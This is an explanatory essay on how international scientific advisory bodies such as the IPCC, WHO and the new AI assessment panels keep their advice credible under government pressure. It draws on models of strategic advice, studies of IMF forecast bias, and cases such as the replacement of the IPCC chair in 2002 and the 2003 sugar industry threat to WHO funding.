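# How international scientific advisory bodies stay credible under pressure from governments, and what this means for AI risk assessment

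## What international advisory bodies do and what makes their advice credible

An international scientific advisory body assesses evidence for many governments but cannot bind any of them. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations (UN) agency for health, convenes expert committees on subjects such as essential medicines and vaccines. Since 2023, governments have also set up two such efforts for artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These bodies do little original research. Their experts read existing research, judge how strong the evidence is, and report what it supports.

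Governments create these bodies, nominate or appoint many of the people in them, and pay for much of their work. They also have a stake in the results. An oil-exporting country may dislike a sentence about fossil fuels, a country with an outbreak may fear travel restrictions, and a country whose companies build advanced AI may not welcome a warning about their products.

### Why governments share advisers

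Large governments already employ climate scientists and epidemiologists, and some now employ people who test AI systems. These advisers may be enough for decisions at home, but giving advice is harder when several governments have to act together. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, explain why, starting with the simplest case. A lone scientist advising a lone official mainly needs to know which question the official has to answer. If another scientist disagrees, the official must decide whom to believe. When there are several officials with different interests, each also cares whether the process was fair to their side.

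A government may distrust another country's national assessment, even if the science is excellent, because a foreign state chose its questions and its authors. If governments share an advisory body, their negotiators can spend less time arguing about whose scientists to trust and more time deciding what to do.

Many countries also lack the means to assess a subject like advanced AI for themselves. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its AI panel gives this as a main purpose: the panel makes its assessments available to all member states simultaneously, whatever their level of technological development. (This is the UN's own case for its panel, so it describes an aim and not yet a result.)

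Advice can also be politically useful. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) analysed interviews with 35 senior WHO staff. The staff said committees provide expertise that the agency lacks and give many countries a share in the advice. One interviewee added that WHO sometimes convenes a committee for "political cover" when it needs little technical input.

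All these uses depend on the body's independence. A minister gains little by citing a panel if everyone believes the minister's office dictated its findings, and a government that wants other countries to act needs them to trust the report. So even a self-interested government has reason to set up a body it does not control. However, the benefits of independence are spread over many reports and years, while a single unwelcome finding may hurt one government right away. Each government would benefit most from a panel that was lenient only towards it.

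In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recounts that developing countries negotiating over the panel wanted a light channel through which governments could guide its administration and governance, along with a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is a participant's account. The dispute was not simply between supporters and opponents of independence, because a country with few scientists of its own may see a government channel as its main protection against a panel that overlooks its circumstances.

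### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The terms usually used to discuss these disputes come from the same group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which argues that scientific advice is more likely to affect decisions when it combines credibility, legitimacy and salience.

Credibility concerns whether the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. A body is credible to its audience to the degree that people believe its statements follow from the evidence. Legitimacy concerns whether the process respected differing values and treated opposing views and interests fairly. A body is legitimate to the degree that governments and the public accept its composition and process as fair. Salience is relevance to a decision that someone has to make. According to Cash and colleagues, the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience because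 the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed, and they largely ignored it.

Most readers cannot check the science themselves, so they judge a report by who took part, which organisation backed it, and whether "interests" seemed to shape the outcome. A report's credibility therefore may not match its accuracy. A government could distort a finding without hurting the body's reputation if nobody noticed, and a rumour of interference could ruin trust in a sound report. Gopinathan and colleagues replaced the word "credibility" with "quality" in their study partly for this reason, and partly because they wanted standards that did not depend on outsiders' opinions.

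Measures that raise one of these attributes can lower another. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a Canadian scientific committee that assessed Atlantic fish stocks worked closely with the federal fisheries department. Cash and colleagues found that such closeness generally makes advice more relevant and more believable to the managers who use it. But inshore fishermen in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia regarded the department, and by association the committee, as politicised. Before the northern cod stock collapsed, the assessments included catch data from the offshore fleet, which claimed that the stock was healthy, but there was no parallel way to include inshore fishermen's observations that catches were falling. The fishermen mainly complained that the process was unfair, though they also doubted the numbers.

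The department later opened its assessments to a wider group, and preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility improved. This evidence is limited, but it indicates that the trade-off is not inevitable. Whether it occurs depends largely on which audience a body has neglected.

### Four ways of producing advice

The IPCC's members are governments, but the scientists who write its reports are volunteers who work without pay from the IPCC (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). Under the IPCC's procedures, these scientists are responsible for the long chapters, but government delegates must approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line (IPCC, 2018).

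WHO's secretariat, its permanent staff in Geneva and elsewhere, convenes outside experts, organises the evidence for them, and in most cases passes their advice on to member states. The experts serve in a personal capacity, meaning they speak for themselves and take no instructions from a government or employer.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. The UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July.

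Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for what became the International AI Safety Report, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), and Bengio, as chair, has the final say over the text. He is also one of the UN panel's two co-chairs.

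The table sets out where governments, or the organisations they fund, enter each process.

| Body | Mandate | Appointment | Money | Evidence | Text | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, under the IPCC procedures | Governments agree each report's scope and outline | Governments elect the Bureau (the leadership) and nominate authors; the Bureau selects them | Governments agree each report's budget | Authors assess the literature; governments comment on drafts | Governments approve the summary and accept the chapters | A protocol covers suspected errors |
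| WHO, as Gopinathan and colleagues describe it | Staff start most work; member states can request some | Staff recruit the experts | Growing dependence on voluntary contributions | Systematic reviews; funders may observe meetings but not appraise evidence | No government vote on most guidance; changes should have the experts' consent | Staff start and coordinate guideline work |
| UN AI panel, from the United Nations and Oweke | General Assembly resolution, limited to non-military AI | Secretary-General proposes, with regard to government nominations; General Assembly appoints | UN bodies supply the secretariat | Existing research | No UN review or approval | Founding resolution sets no working methods; the panel must write its own |
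| International AI Safety Report, from Bengio and the UK government | Summit governments requested it; the UK commissioned it | The UK chose the chair; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers | The UK supplies the secretariat | Existing research | Nominees advise; the chair decides | The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report |

Governments have a formal role at almost every stage of an IPCC report. Their role in the UN panel mostly ends once its members are appointed. The International AI Safety Report falls somewhere between the two. The UK government based the report's guiding principles partly on IPCC practice, but gave the final say to the chair rather than to a meeting of governments.

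The IPCC gains governments' endorsement by involving them this closely. In its fact sheet on how it approves reports, the IPCC describes that endorsement as underpinning a report's authority, and a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to disown the summary later. The two AI bodies can't count on such endorsement, but they also don't have to negotiate their wording with the governments that will use it.

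A government can have more influence over an advisory body than its formal role suggests. Objections in an IPCC session are made in front of other governments and the authors, but a private request to the office that hosts a secretariat may leave no record. Both AI bodies depend on such offices. The UN describes its secretariat's role as "enabling" and says it does not direct the panel's scientific work. WHO's experience suggests that staff can find it hard to respect this limit even when no government is involved. One official told Gopinathan and colleagues that it was difficult not to tell a committee what its report should contain, because staff believed they knew how things should work.

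### Legitimate input and pressure

State pressure is any attempt by a government to change advice without using evidence or argument about evidence. Plenty of contact between governments and experts is not pressure in this sense, and advisory bodies ask for much of it. For example, the IPCC (2024) expects each government's focal point, the office that handles its dealings with the panel, to arrange comments on whether drafts are accurate, complete and balanced.

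Suppose a draft contains an outdated figure for a country's emissions, and the environment ministry sends a newer figure with the data behind it. The authors can check the data and then accept or reject the correction. The ministry's motive may well be embarrassment, but that doesn't affect whether the new figure is right. A delegate who asks for a clearer sentence also helps the authors, as long as the meaning stays the same. Now suppose the ministry sends no data and threatens to block the summary, or to stop its funding, unless the authors remove the figure. If they remove it, they are responding to the threat without any new evidence about the emissions.

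In practice, it is often hard to tell scientific objections from political pressure. Cash and colleagues cite work which found that opponents of an assessment's implications tend to stress uncertainty and scientific disagreement. Each such comment is presented as an argument about evidence, and some will be correct. The exchange becomes pressure when the authors have answered the argument and the government keeps insisting, relying on their need for its consent. A request for clarity can also produce a vaguer sentence than the original. Outsiders can judge such exchanges better when they can read them, and the IPCC publishes review comments on its drafts with the authors' responses, though only once the report is final.

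How much government input is legitimate also depends on whether the experts are recommending action or describing evidence. WHO guidelines recommend action, so they should take account of cost, feasibility and local values, which governments know a good deal about. A health ministry can usefully explain, for example, why its clinics could not carry out a proposed treatment. One WHO interviewee wanted scientists to control the reviews of evidence but policymakers to help draft the recommendations, since these have to be realistic. The IPCC and the two AI bodies, by contrast, describe the evidence without prescribing policy. If they find that a risk is growing, they have no reason to change that finding because a government considers it inconvenient or impractical.

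Governments may also decide openly which questions a body should answer. The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. This is a large omission, but anyone who reads the mandate can see it and look elsewhere for an assessment of autonomous weapons. If the members instead dropped a finding about civilian AI after a call from a foreign ministry, readers would have no way of knowing why it was missing.

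## How pressure changes what a reader can learn from advice

Readers of an international assessment usually can't tell whether a government pressed for changes, but they often have a fair idea of what the governments involved wanted and can allow for it when deciding how much to believe. Economists and political scientists have worked out parts of this problem by modeling advice from someone with a stake in the decision.

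### Why an interested adviser becomes vague

The usual starting point is the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, and the decision-maker acts on the adviser's report. Both care about the result, but they prefer different actions. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the adviser can send any message without direct penalty and the decision-maker cannot check it.

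Suppose a risk can take any value from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and a government wants the strength of its response to match the risk. An advisory body knows the true value but depends on a funder that dislikes strong measures, so it wants a response 10 points weaker than the government would choose. If the government believed exact figures, the body would report 40 when the risk was 50. The government would learn to add 10 to every figure, the body would then subtract another 10, and eventually the government could learn nothing about the risk from the figures.

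The body can still credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. A government that hears "above 70" responds at 85, the middle of that range, and one that hears "below 70" responds at 35. When the risk is exactly 70, the body would like a response of 60, which is equally far from both. At any higher risk it prefers the stronger response, and at any lower risk the weaker one, so it has no reason to lie. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in their model always reports only the range in which the truth lies. In this example, a disagreement of 5 points would allow three ranges, while with a disagreement of 25 points or more the body could not credibly report anything about the risk.

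The ranges also differ in size. "Above 70" covers 30 points on the risk scale, while "below 70" covers 70. An adviser that leans towards reassurance therefore tells its readers more when it raises an alarm.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, but the advice is worthless if their interests are directly opposed. International advisory bodies mostly fall between these extremes, since they and the governments they advise both want to avoid disasters but may disagree about how much caution is justified.

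Real advisers also can't say whatever they like. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where an adviser can make any claim without penalty, to models where an adviser can withhold evidence but not lie about it. A panel that summarises published research is closer to the second, because other scientists would probably catch an invented result but may not notice an omitted one.

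### When governments can believe a warning

Much of this theory implies that people should believe advisers only when they speak against their known leanings, which is awkward for a body whose job is to give warnings. In *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, Fang and Stone (2012) ask, for example, how WHO can convince governments that an outbreak is really dangerous if they think it always favours extreme precautions.

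Their model has an international organisation, a government and a domestic expert. There is an even chance that a crisis is coming. The organisation receives a private signal, which is right more often than not, and makes a public announcement. The government then either sets policy itself or leaves the decision to the expert, who has a more accurate signal. Everyone except a biased expert wants the policy to fit the facts, but only the government bears the burden of changing it, so it leans towards doing nothing.

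Fang and Stone leave the accuracy of the signals open, but some numbers make the difficulty easier to see. Let the organisation's signal be right 70% of the time and the expert's 90%. Suppose the organisation's signal indicates no crisis. If it reports this honestly, the government does nothing and is wrong 30% of the time. The expert would be wrong only 10% of the time, so the organisation would rather have the expert decide, and it can bring this about by announcing a crisis. The government foresees this and ignores the warning. (This applies when changing policy is moderately costly. If change is very cheap the government always turns to the expert, and if it is very expensive it never does, whatever the organisation announces.)

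The expert could also be an activist who favours strong action regardless of the facts, and who would therefore be wrong 70% of the time after a signal of no crisis. Once the chance of getting an activist exceeds a third, the organisation does better by telling the truth and letting the government do nothing. Its warnings then become believable, because it would not risk handing the decision to an activist unless it thought a crisis was likely. An expert who may be biased towards the status quo does not have this effect, because such an expert would do what the government would have done anyway, and the organisation loses nothing by giving a false warning.

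Fang and Stone conclude that international organisations are most credible when they are more moderate than the activists in a country's own debate. This depends on the government knowing how accurate each signal is and how likely the expert is to be biased. Their main climate example, China's appointment of an engineer with renewable-energy experience as science minister after the IPCC's 2007 report, fits the model but doesn't test it. The model also leaves out pressure from governments. In it, the organisation exaggerates because it does not pay for the policy.

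### What a warning and its absence are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how government pressure on an advisory body changes what a reader can learn from its advice. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being high-risk. An independent body warns in 90% of high-risk cases and, mistakenly, in 10% of low-risk cases.

In 1,000 such assessments, 300 would concern high-risk technologies and 700 low-risk ones. The body would issue 270 correct warnings and 70 false alarms, so about 79% of the technologies it warned about would be high-risk (270 of 340). Of the 660 it did not warn about, 30 would be high-risk, or about 4.5%.

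Now suppose that pressure suppresses half of the correct warnings and half of the false alarms. The body publishes 135 correct warnings and 35 false alarms, so a published warning still means a 79% chance of high risk. But readers can't tell the 170 suppressed warnings from cases where the body found no reason to warn. The "no warning" group grows to 830 cases, of which 165 are high-risk, so the chance of high risk after "no warning" rises from 4.5% to about 20%.

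The suppression rate is the share of justified warnings that the body doesn't publish because of pressure. A warning is justified if the body's honest reading of the evidence supports it, even if it later proves to be a false alarm. The table shows how different rates affect the example.

| Suppression rate | Chance of high risk after "no warning" | Chance of high risk after a published warning |
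|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 79% |
| 10% | 8% | 79% |
| 25% | 13% | 79% |
| 50% | 20% | 79% |
| 100% | 30% | No warnings published |

Even a 10% rate nearly doubles the risk that remains when a report gives no warning. At 100%, readers learn nothing from the lack of a warning, so their estimate of the risk stays at the initial 30%.

Governments can also press an advisory body to issue more warnings, for example when they want grounds for restricting a rival's products. Suppose this pressure turns a quarter of the "no warning" findings into warnings. The body then issues 505 warnings, of which about 278 on average concern high-risk technologies, so a technology that gets a warning has only about a 55% chance of being high-risk. A technology that gets no warning still has a 4.5% chance, because the body reports "no warning" only when it found no reason to warn.

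Readers who know which conclusions a panel is under pressure to reach should discount statements that support those conclusions, but they can take contrary statements almost at face value. For example, a panel's warnings are still worth reading even when it is under heavy pressure to reassure.

This becomes much harder when readers disagree about the direction of the pressure. Suppose one government thinks that countries with large AI companies have suppressed half of a panel's warnings, and another thinks that those countries' rivals have turned a quarter of its reassurances into warnings. Both governments start at 30%. If the panel warns, the first moves to 79% and the second to 55%. If it does not warn, they move to 20% and 4.5%. The two governments end up disagreeing whatever the panel publishes, though both have reasoned correctly from their own beliefs about the pressure.

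A reader who considers the two kinds of pressure equally likely loses some information either way, and would put the risk at about 61% after a warning and about 14% after "no warning". A warning would also raise the reader's estimate that the pressure runs towards alarm from 50% to about 75%, even without new evidence of interference, because warnings are more common under that kind of pressure.

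### Measured bias at the International Monetary Fund

For most scientific assessments, researchers can't observe how the text would have read without pressure. Economic forecasts are easier to study because researchers can compare them with the actual figures a year or so later. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts for most countries, but it also lends to governments in financial trouble, so it has interests that a purely advisory body lacks.

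*The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) tested whether errors in the IMF's growth and inflation forecasts varied with how often a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. It covered up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005, and measured each error as the IMF's autumn forecast for the following year minus the actual figure. It controlled for fixed differences between countries and for factors such as debt and elections. The US held about 17% of the votes at the IMF, enough to veto major decisions.

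The study found the clearest pattern in the IMF's inflation forecasts before elections, when a low forecast is most useful to a government. In a full pre-election year, each additional ten percentage points of voting agreement with the US lowered the forecast, relative to actual inflation, by about 1.1 points more than in other years. For Kenya, which voted with the US only 21% of the time and had an election approaching, the IMF forecast 5% inflation for 2002, but actual inflation was 2%. For France, which voted with the US 54% of the time, the forecast for 2001 was 0.7 points too low.

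Growth forecasts were also more optimistic for countries that voted with the US, but this result is less reliable. Under one statistical method, voting with the US as often as France (52%) rather than Venezuela (14%) was associated with a growth forecast about 0.9 percentage points higher. Another method gave an effect about nine times as large, but that effect changed sign when Dreher and colleagues left out countries with poor credit ratings.

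As Dreher and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that anyone deliberately changed a forecast, although IMF insiders had told them informally that staff adjust the results of the Fund's economic model. IMF staff also consult national officials, so some of the bias may begin in a country's own finance ministry. UN votes are a rough measure of influence because the Treasury handles most US policy towards the IMF. Some bias may also serve the IMF itself. By one method, countries that owed a larger share of its loans received lower inflation forecasts, which would make its past lending look wiser.

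General optimism is even weaker evidence of pressure. *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) confirms that IMF growth forecasts for 29 economies were too optimistic between 1999 and 2023. It also finds that the forecasts took too little account of growth in the US and China, a mistake forecasters could make without favouring an ally.

Later work on debt shows more closely where political preferences may enter. The IMF and the World Bank jointly assess whether low-income countries can repay what they owe. Fixed rules produce a risk rating, which staff may override. *Room for discretion* (Lang and Presbitero, 2018) compares the ratings under the rules with the official ones, using internal data on every such assessment from December 2006 to January 2015. Countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders were more likely to have their rating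 improved, especially in election years and when the result under the rules was not clear-cut. This is stronger evidence than forecast errors alone, because it isolates the step where staff used their judgement. It also suggests that readers should worry most about borderline findings, where a favourable decision is easiest to defend.

*The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2026) extended this work to 1,013 assessments of 78 countries between 2005 and 2024. Countries closer to the US received better ratings than their economic circumstances predicted, while countries that received more Chinese aid received worse ones. The paper found no consistent effect on growth forecasts and only a weak link between US alignment and debt forecasts. It is a working draft, with about 100 assessments still to be added. If the pattern holds, pressure raises a single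 institution's ratings for some countries and lowers them for others. Readers would then have reason to be warier of a reassuring rating for a US ally and of an alarming one for a country close to China.

Honest mistakes make such bias harder to detect. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, debt assessments raise false alarms and miss crises in about one-third of cases each. If the body in the worked example made both errors at that rate, "no warning" would leave an 18% chance of high risk even without pressure. Suppressing half the warnings would raise this to about 26%, a smaller increase than before because the advice was less informative to begin with. Carnegie also says the staff's use of judgement is often opaque. Critics suspect the IMF and World Bank both of justifying loans and debt relief and of undermining the case for them, so their readers don't agree on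 the direction of the bias either.

### Softer wording and self-censorship

The worked example assumes that a body either publishes a warning or suppresses it, and that pressure removes correct and mistaken warnings at the same rate. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. It matters which warnings a government can stop, as well as how many. A government may know more about its own risks than the panel does, and fight hardest against the correct warnings. If pressure removes half of the correct warnings and no false alarms, a published warning has only a 66% chance of being correct. But authors may instead give way only where their evidence is weak. If pressure removes half of the false alarms and no correct warnings, the chance is 89%.

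Governments can also get much of what they want by weakening a warning instead of stopping it. Delegates get material deleted from the climate panel's summaries, but a weaker verb or a longer list of uncertainties may serve them nearly as well, and authors can accept such changes more easily than deletions.

Suppose a body under pressure replaces half of its warnings with a sentence such as "the risk merits further study". If it used that sentence only in place of warnings, readers would soon learn to treat it as a warning. The sentence conceals a warning only if the body also uses it when it has found little risk. If the body uses it for half of its "no warning" findings too, the sentence appears in 500 of the 1,000 reports, and 150 of those 500 concern high-risk technologies. That is 30%, the same probability readers assigned before they opened the report. Clear warnings and clear reassurances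 are as informative as before, but the body issues only half as many of them.

The one advantage of vagueness over suppression is that readers can see it. When a report contains no warning, they cannot tell whether there was nothing to warn about or the warning was suppressed, but they can notice when a sentence says very little that is definite. This helps only careful readers. A busy official may take "merits further study" to mean that there is no urgent problem, in which case the vague sentence is as misleading as leaving the warning out.

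Some evidence suggests that tone varies with politics. Cheng and colleagues found 78 debt assessments that rated a country at moderate risk or worse but opened in positive language. This mismatch was more common for countries that received more US aid. They used ChatGPT to classify the tone, so the measure is crude, but it picks up softening that a study of ratings alone would miss.

Experts may also soften a finding before anyone asks them to. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the Fund's monitoring of the world economy in 2004–07, before the global financial crisis. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois describes IMF staff in those years censoring themselves when dealing with large shareholder countries, even without overt political pressure. The essay also attributes the IMF's failure to see the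 danger to blind spots shared with much of the economics profession, departments that resisted sharing information, and managers who discouraged dissent. Self-censorship therefore explains only part of the failure, and some staff may not have noticed the risks.

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of the same habit in debt assessments. They found that temporary members of the UN Security Council, whose votes Washington wants, did not receive better assessments, which they took as evidence against Washington pressing staff directly. The advantage for US allies also did not shrink in US election years, when rescuing other countries is unpopular. It should have shrunk if staff rated allies as safer because they expected the US to rescue them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that staff have probably absorbed the preferences of the major shareholders, but they reached this mostly by elimination.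 They found only weak evidence that countries with a seat on the World Bank's board fared better, as they should if staff wanted to please the people they answer to.

Readers lose as much from self-censorship of this kind as from state pressure, because the calculation does not depend on who removed the warning. It is not state pressure in the strict sense, since no government has attempted anything. This makes it harder to expose, because publishing the record of governments' requests would reveal nothing if nobody made a request.

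The Independent Evaluation Office recommended stronger incentives for staff to "speak truth to power" and more room for dissenting views. In their response, IMF staff (2011) wanted frank discussion of countries' weaknesses, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". A private warning may well be enough to make that country's government act. But other governments and the public see only the softer published version, so the suppression rate for the same advice can be zero for the government that was warned and high for everyone else.

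## Pressure through appointments, mandates, money and withdrawal

A government that wants a gentler report can act before a draft exists by trying to influence who leads the advisory body, what it studies, when it reports and how much money it has. Readers cannot detect this pressure by comparing drafts, because it involves no edits to the text.

### How Robert Watson lost the chair of the climate panel

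Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, had led the IPCC since the mid-1990s and spoke openly about the role of fossil fuels in warming. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became US president, the Exxon lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a White House official a memo about the panel, according to the archive Climate Files. The memo contained the question "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?", CBS News reported. It also recommended keeping "Clinton/Gore proponents" out of US decisions at IPCC meetings.

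The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, obtained the memo through a freedom of information request and published it in April 2002 with *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002). ExxonMobil disputed part of this account, telling BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo, that it had only passed it on, and that it had no official position on who should chair the panel.

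The Bush administration declined to renominate Watson. India was the only country to nominate a candidate before the March deadline, choosing Rajendra Pachauri, an energy economist (Lewis, 2002). On 19 April, governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49, with one vote per country. Diplomats described a behind-the-scenes US campaign to turn developing countries against Watson, according to a Guardian report quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *Twenty years ago today Exxon got a top climate scientist sacked* (2022). Pachauri said he learnt of US support only from the media, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002).

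These documents show that someone asked the White House to remove Watson and that the administration withdrew its support 14 months later. They don't show that the memo caused the decision, since a new administration may have wanted a less outspoken chair anyway. The United States also couldn't remove him alone, and Watson would have kept the post if 14 of the 76 countries that voted for Pachauri had voted for him instead. Some of those countries had their own reason to prefer Pachauri. One supporter of the change told CBS News that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate for the first time. The British government had wanted Watson to stay as chair or co-chair, but a minister told the House of Lords days later that Pachauri was "also well respected" and had won a clear majority (Hansard, 2002).

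Governments are entitled to vote against a chair. The vote becomes pressure on the advice if a government is trying to change what the panel concludes, but outsiders can rarely establish whether it is.

Later IPCC reports give little sign that Watson's defeat made the panel more timid. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a report by the German news agency dpa, describes the tone of IPCC reports as increasingly alarming since 1990, and attributes this to more precise models and to predictions that came true sooner than expected. Nobody can know how the 2007 report would have read with Watson in charge, but the difference may have been small, because authors write the chapters and governments approve the summary whoever is chair. His defeat more plausibly affected later chairs, who have all known that an outspoken chair lost his post. Members of the UN's AI panel, whom the General Assembly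 appoints, can know this too. That knowledge may encourage self-censorship like that described at the IMF.

### What the panel studies and when it reports

Developing countries have used governments' say over the outlines of IPCC reports to widen the panel's work, though the scientists who write the chapters still have to work out the findings. According to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the next assessment will include the IPCC's first chapters on climate finance and on irreversible harm to countries, both of which matter to many poorer states. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, a scientist who represents India at the IPCC, still complains that the panel sometimes avoids questions of equity. He argues that its emissions scenarios give too little weight to rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' development needs.

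The date of a report can matter as much as its outline. The IPCC's seventh assessment consists of three main reports, on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). At a UN summit in late 2028, governments will complete the second "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress on climate change. They disagree about whether all three reports should appear before then.

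Robert Vautard, one of the scientists leading the work, told Reuters that governments typically approve such timetables in "a matter of minutes". This time they failed to agree on one at six consecutive meetings between early 2024 and October 2026. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa, they narrowed the choice to four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, sets out all four.

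| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from the scientists leading the reports | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3, based on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Reuters also counts Kenya and China among the countries pressing for more time. They argue that a fast schedule favours rich countries. Scientists elsewhere may struggle to publish new research before the cut-off or to take time off for unpaid IPCC work, and small ministries have to review thousands of pages.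 Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, said a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Russia also argues that tying the assessment to UN negotiations threatens the panel's independence.

On the other side, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries signed a letter in October 2026 against separating UN climate policy from the IPCC's evidence, as ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reported. Without the new reports, negotiators would have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022, which predate the first year in which global temperatures averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Supporters of the earlier dates also point out that major oil producers are among the most vocal advocates of delay. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic".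 Russia's economy ministry called the focus on oil producers a "deliberate misrepresentation".

Each side accuses the other of politicising the science, and neither is entirely convincing. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. None of the four options would deliver all three reports by then, and even the fastest would be in time only for the political negotiations that follow. But the publication dates for the physical science report differ by no more than a month across the four options. The dispute is over when to publish the reports on damage and on cutting emissions, which bear most directly on what governments should do or pay. Some report has to come last, so this pattern does not prove a motive.

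The concern about participation is legitimate, but many of the countries it applies to do not want the delay. The Least Developed Countries group said it was worried by proposals for longer timelines. Zambia argued that the panel could meet the 2028 deadline and still protect developing countries by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving them more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. A government concerned only about inclusion would have reason to support this approach. The long dispute also makes it harder for these countries to take part. A 2025 session in Hangzhou overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegations from small islands and the poorest states had gone home before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*.

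In March 2026 the timetable dispute began to affect the panel's funding. Saudi Arabia insisted on discussing the timetable and warned that deferring it could mean "the budget would not be approved", as Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reported. The warning may have been a prediction rather than a threat. The October meeting ended with neither a timetable nor a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called the result a "serious funding crisis".

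Governments met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* put at $11.7 million. They postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's secretariat said that work on all the planned reports could continue, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026). However, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted publication in 2029 have got much of what they wanted without persuading anyone, because the panel decides by consensus and the reports are delayed when governments don't agree.

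A report that arrives after the decision it was meant to inform loses salience, even if its findings are the same or the extra time has improved it. But a missing report is easy to notice, unlike a suppressed warning.

### Who pays for advice

The climate panel costs little by international standards. WHO needs far more money because it runs health programmes as well as expert committees, and it depends on contributions that come with different conditions.

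Assessed contributions are the dues that member states owe, on a scale based mainly on the size of their economies. Voluntary contributions are whatever governments, foundations and others choose to give on top. Donors earmark much of this voluntary money, meaning that they restrict it to a programme or purpose of their choice. A donor that dislikes a line of work can simply not fund it, and has no need to threaten anyone. (Pooled funding, where donors pay into a common pot, weakens this link.)

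A government can withhold even its dues, which should be WHO's safest income because countries owe them whether or not they like its latest advice. The United States paid no dues for 2024 or 2025 and left a debt of $278 million, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. CIDRAP also reports that the US had provided about 20% of WHO's operational budget. WHO's management can hardly ignore the politics of a country that provides that much of its budget, and an industry that can influence the US government may not need to persuade WHO's experts.

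In 2003, the US sugar industry threatened WHO's funding over an expert report on diet and chronic disease. The report, which WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) were about to publish, advised that free sugars, mainly those added to food, should provide no more than 10% of a person's energy. Andrew Briscoe, president of the Sugar Association, wrote to WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, that his group would ask members of Congress to "challenge future funding" of the $406 million US contribution. *Big sugar's "thuggish" tactics come under fire*, by CSPI, a consumer group that supported the report, quotes the letter. WHO insiders called the threat tantamount to blackmail and worse than anything from the tobacco lobby, according to Mail & Guardian's *Sugar industry threatens to scupper WHO* (2003).

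The association also disputed the evidence. In FoodNavigator's *Sugar industry speaks out on WHO report, again* (2003), Briscoe insisted that health policy must follow "the preponderance of scientific evidence". His group said that the 10% limit rested on only 11 scientific references, and cited a US Institute of Medicine report to claim that sugar could safely provide up to a quarter of a person's energy. The institute's president replied, in a letter to the US health secretary, that its report had not set a specific limit for a healthy diet. Shiriki Kumanyika, an American co-author of the WHO and FAO report, pointed out that a 1990 WHO report had recommended the same 10%, and that US dietary advice was virtually identical.

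WHO and FAO published the report on 23 April 2003 with the limit intact. The experts had not needed any government's vote.

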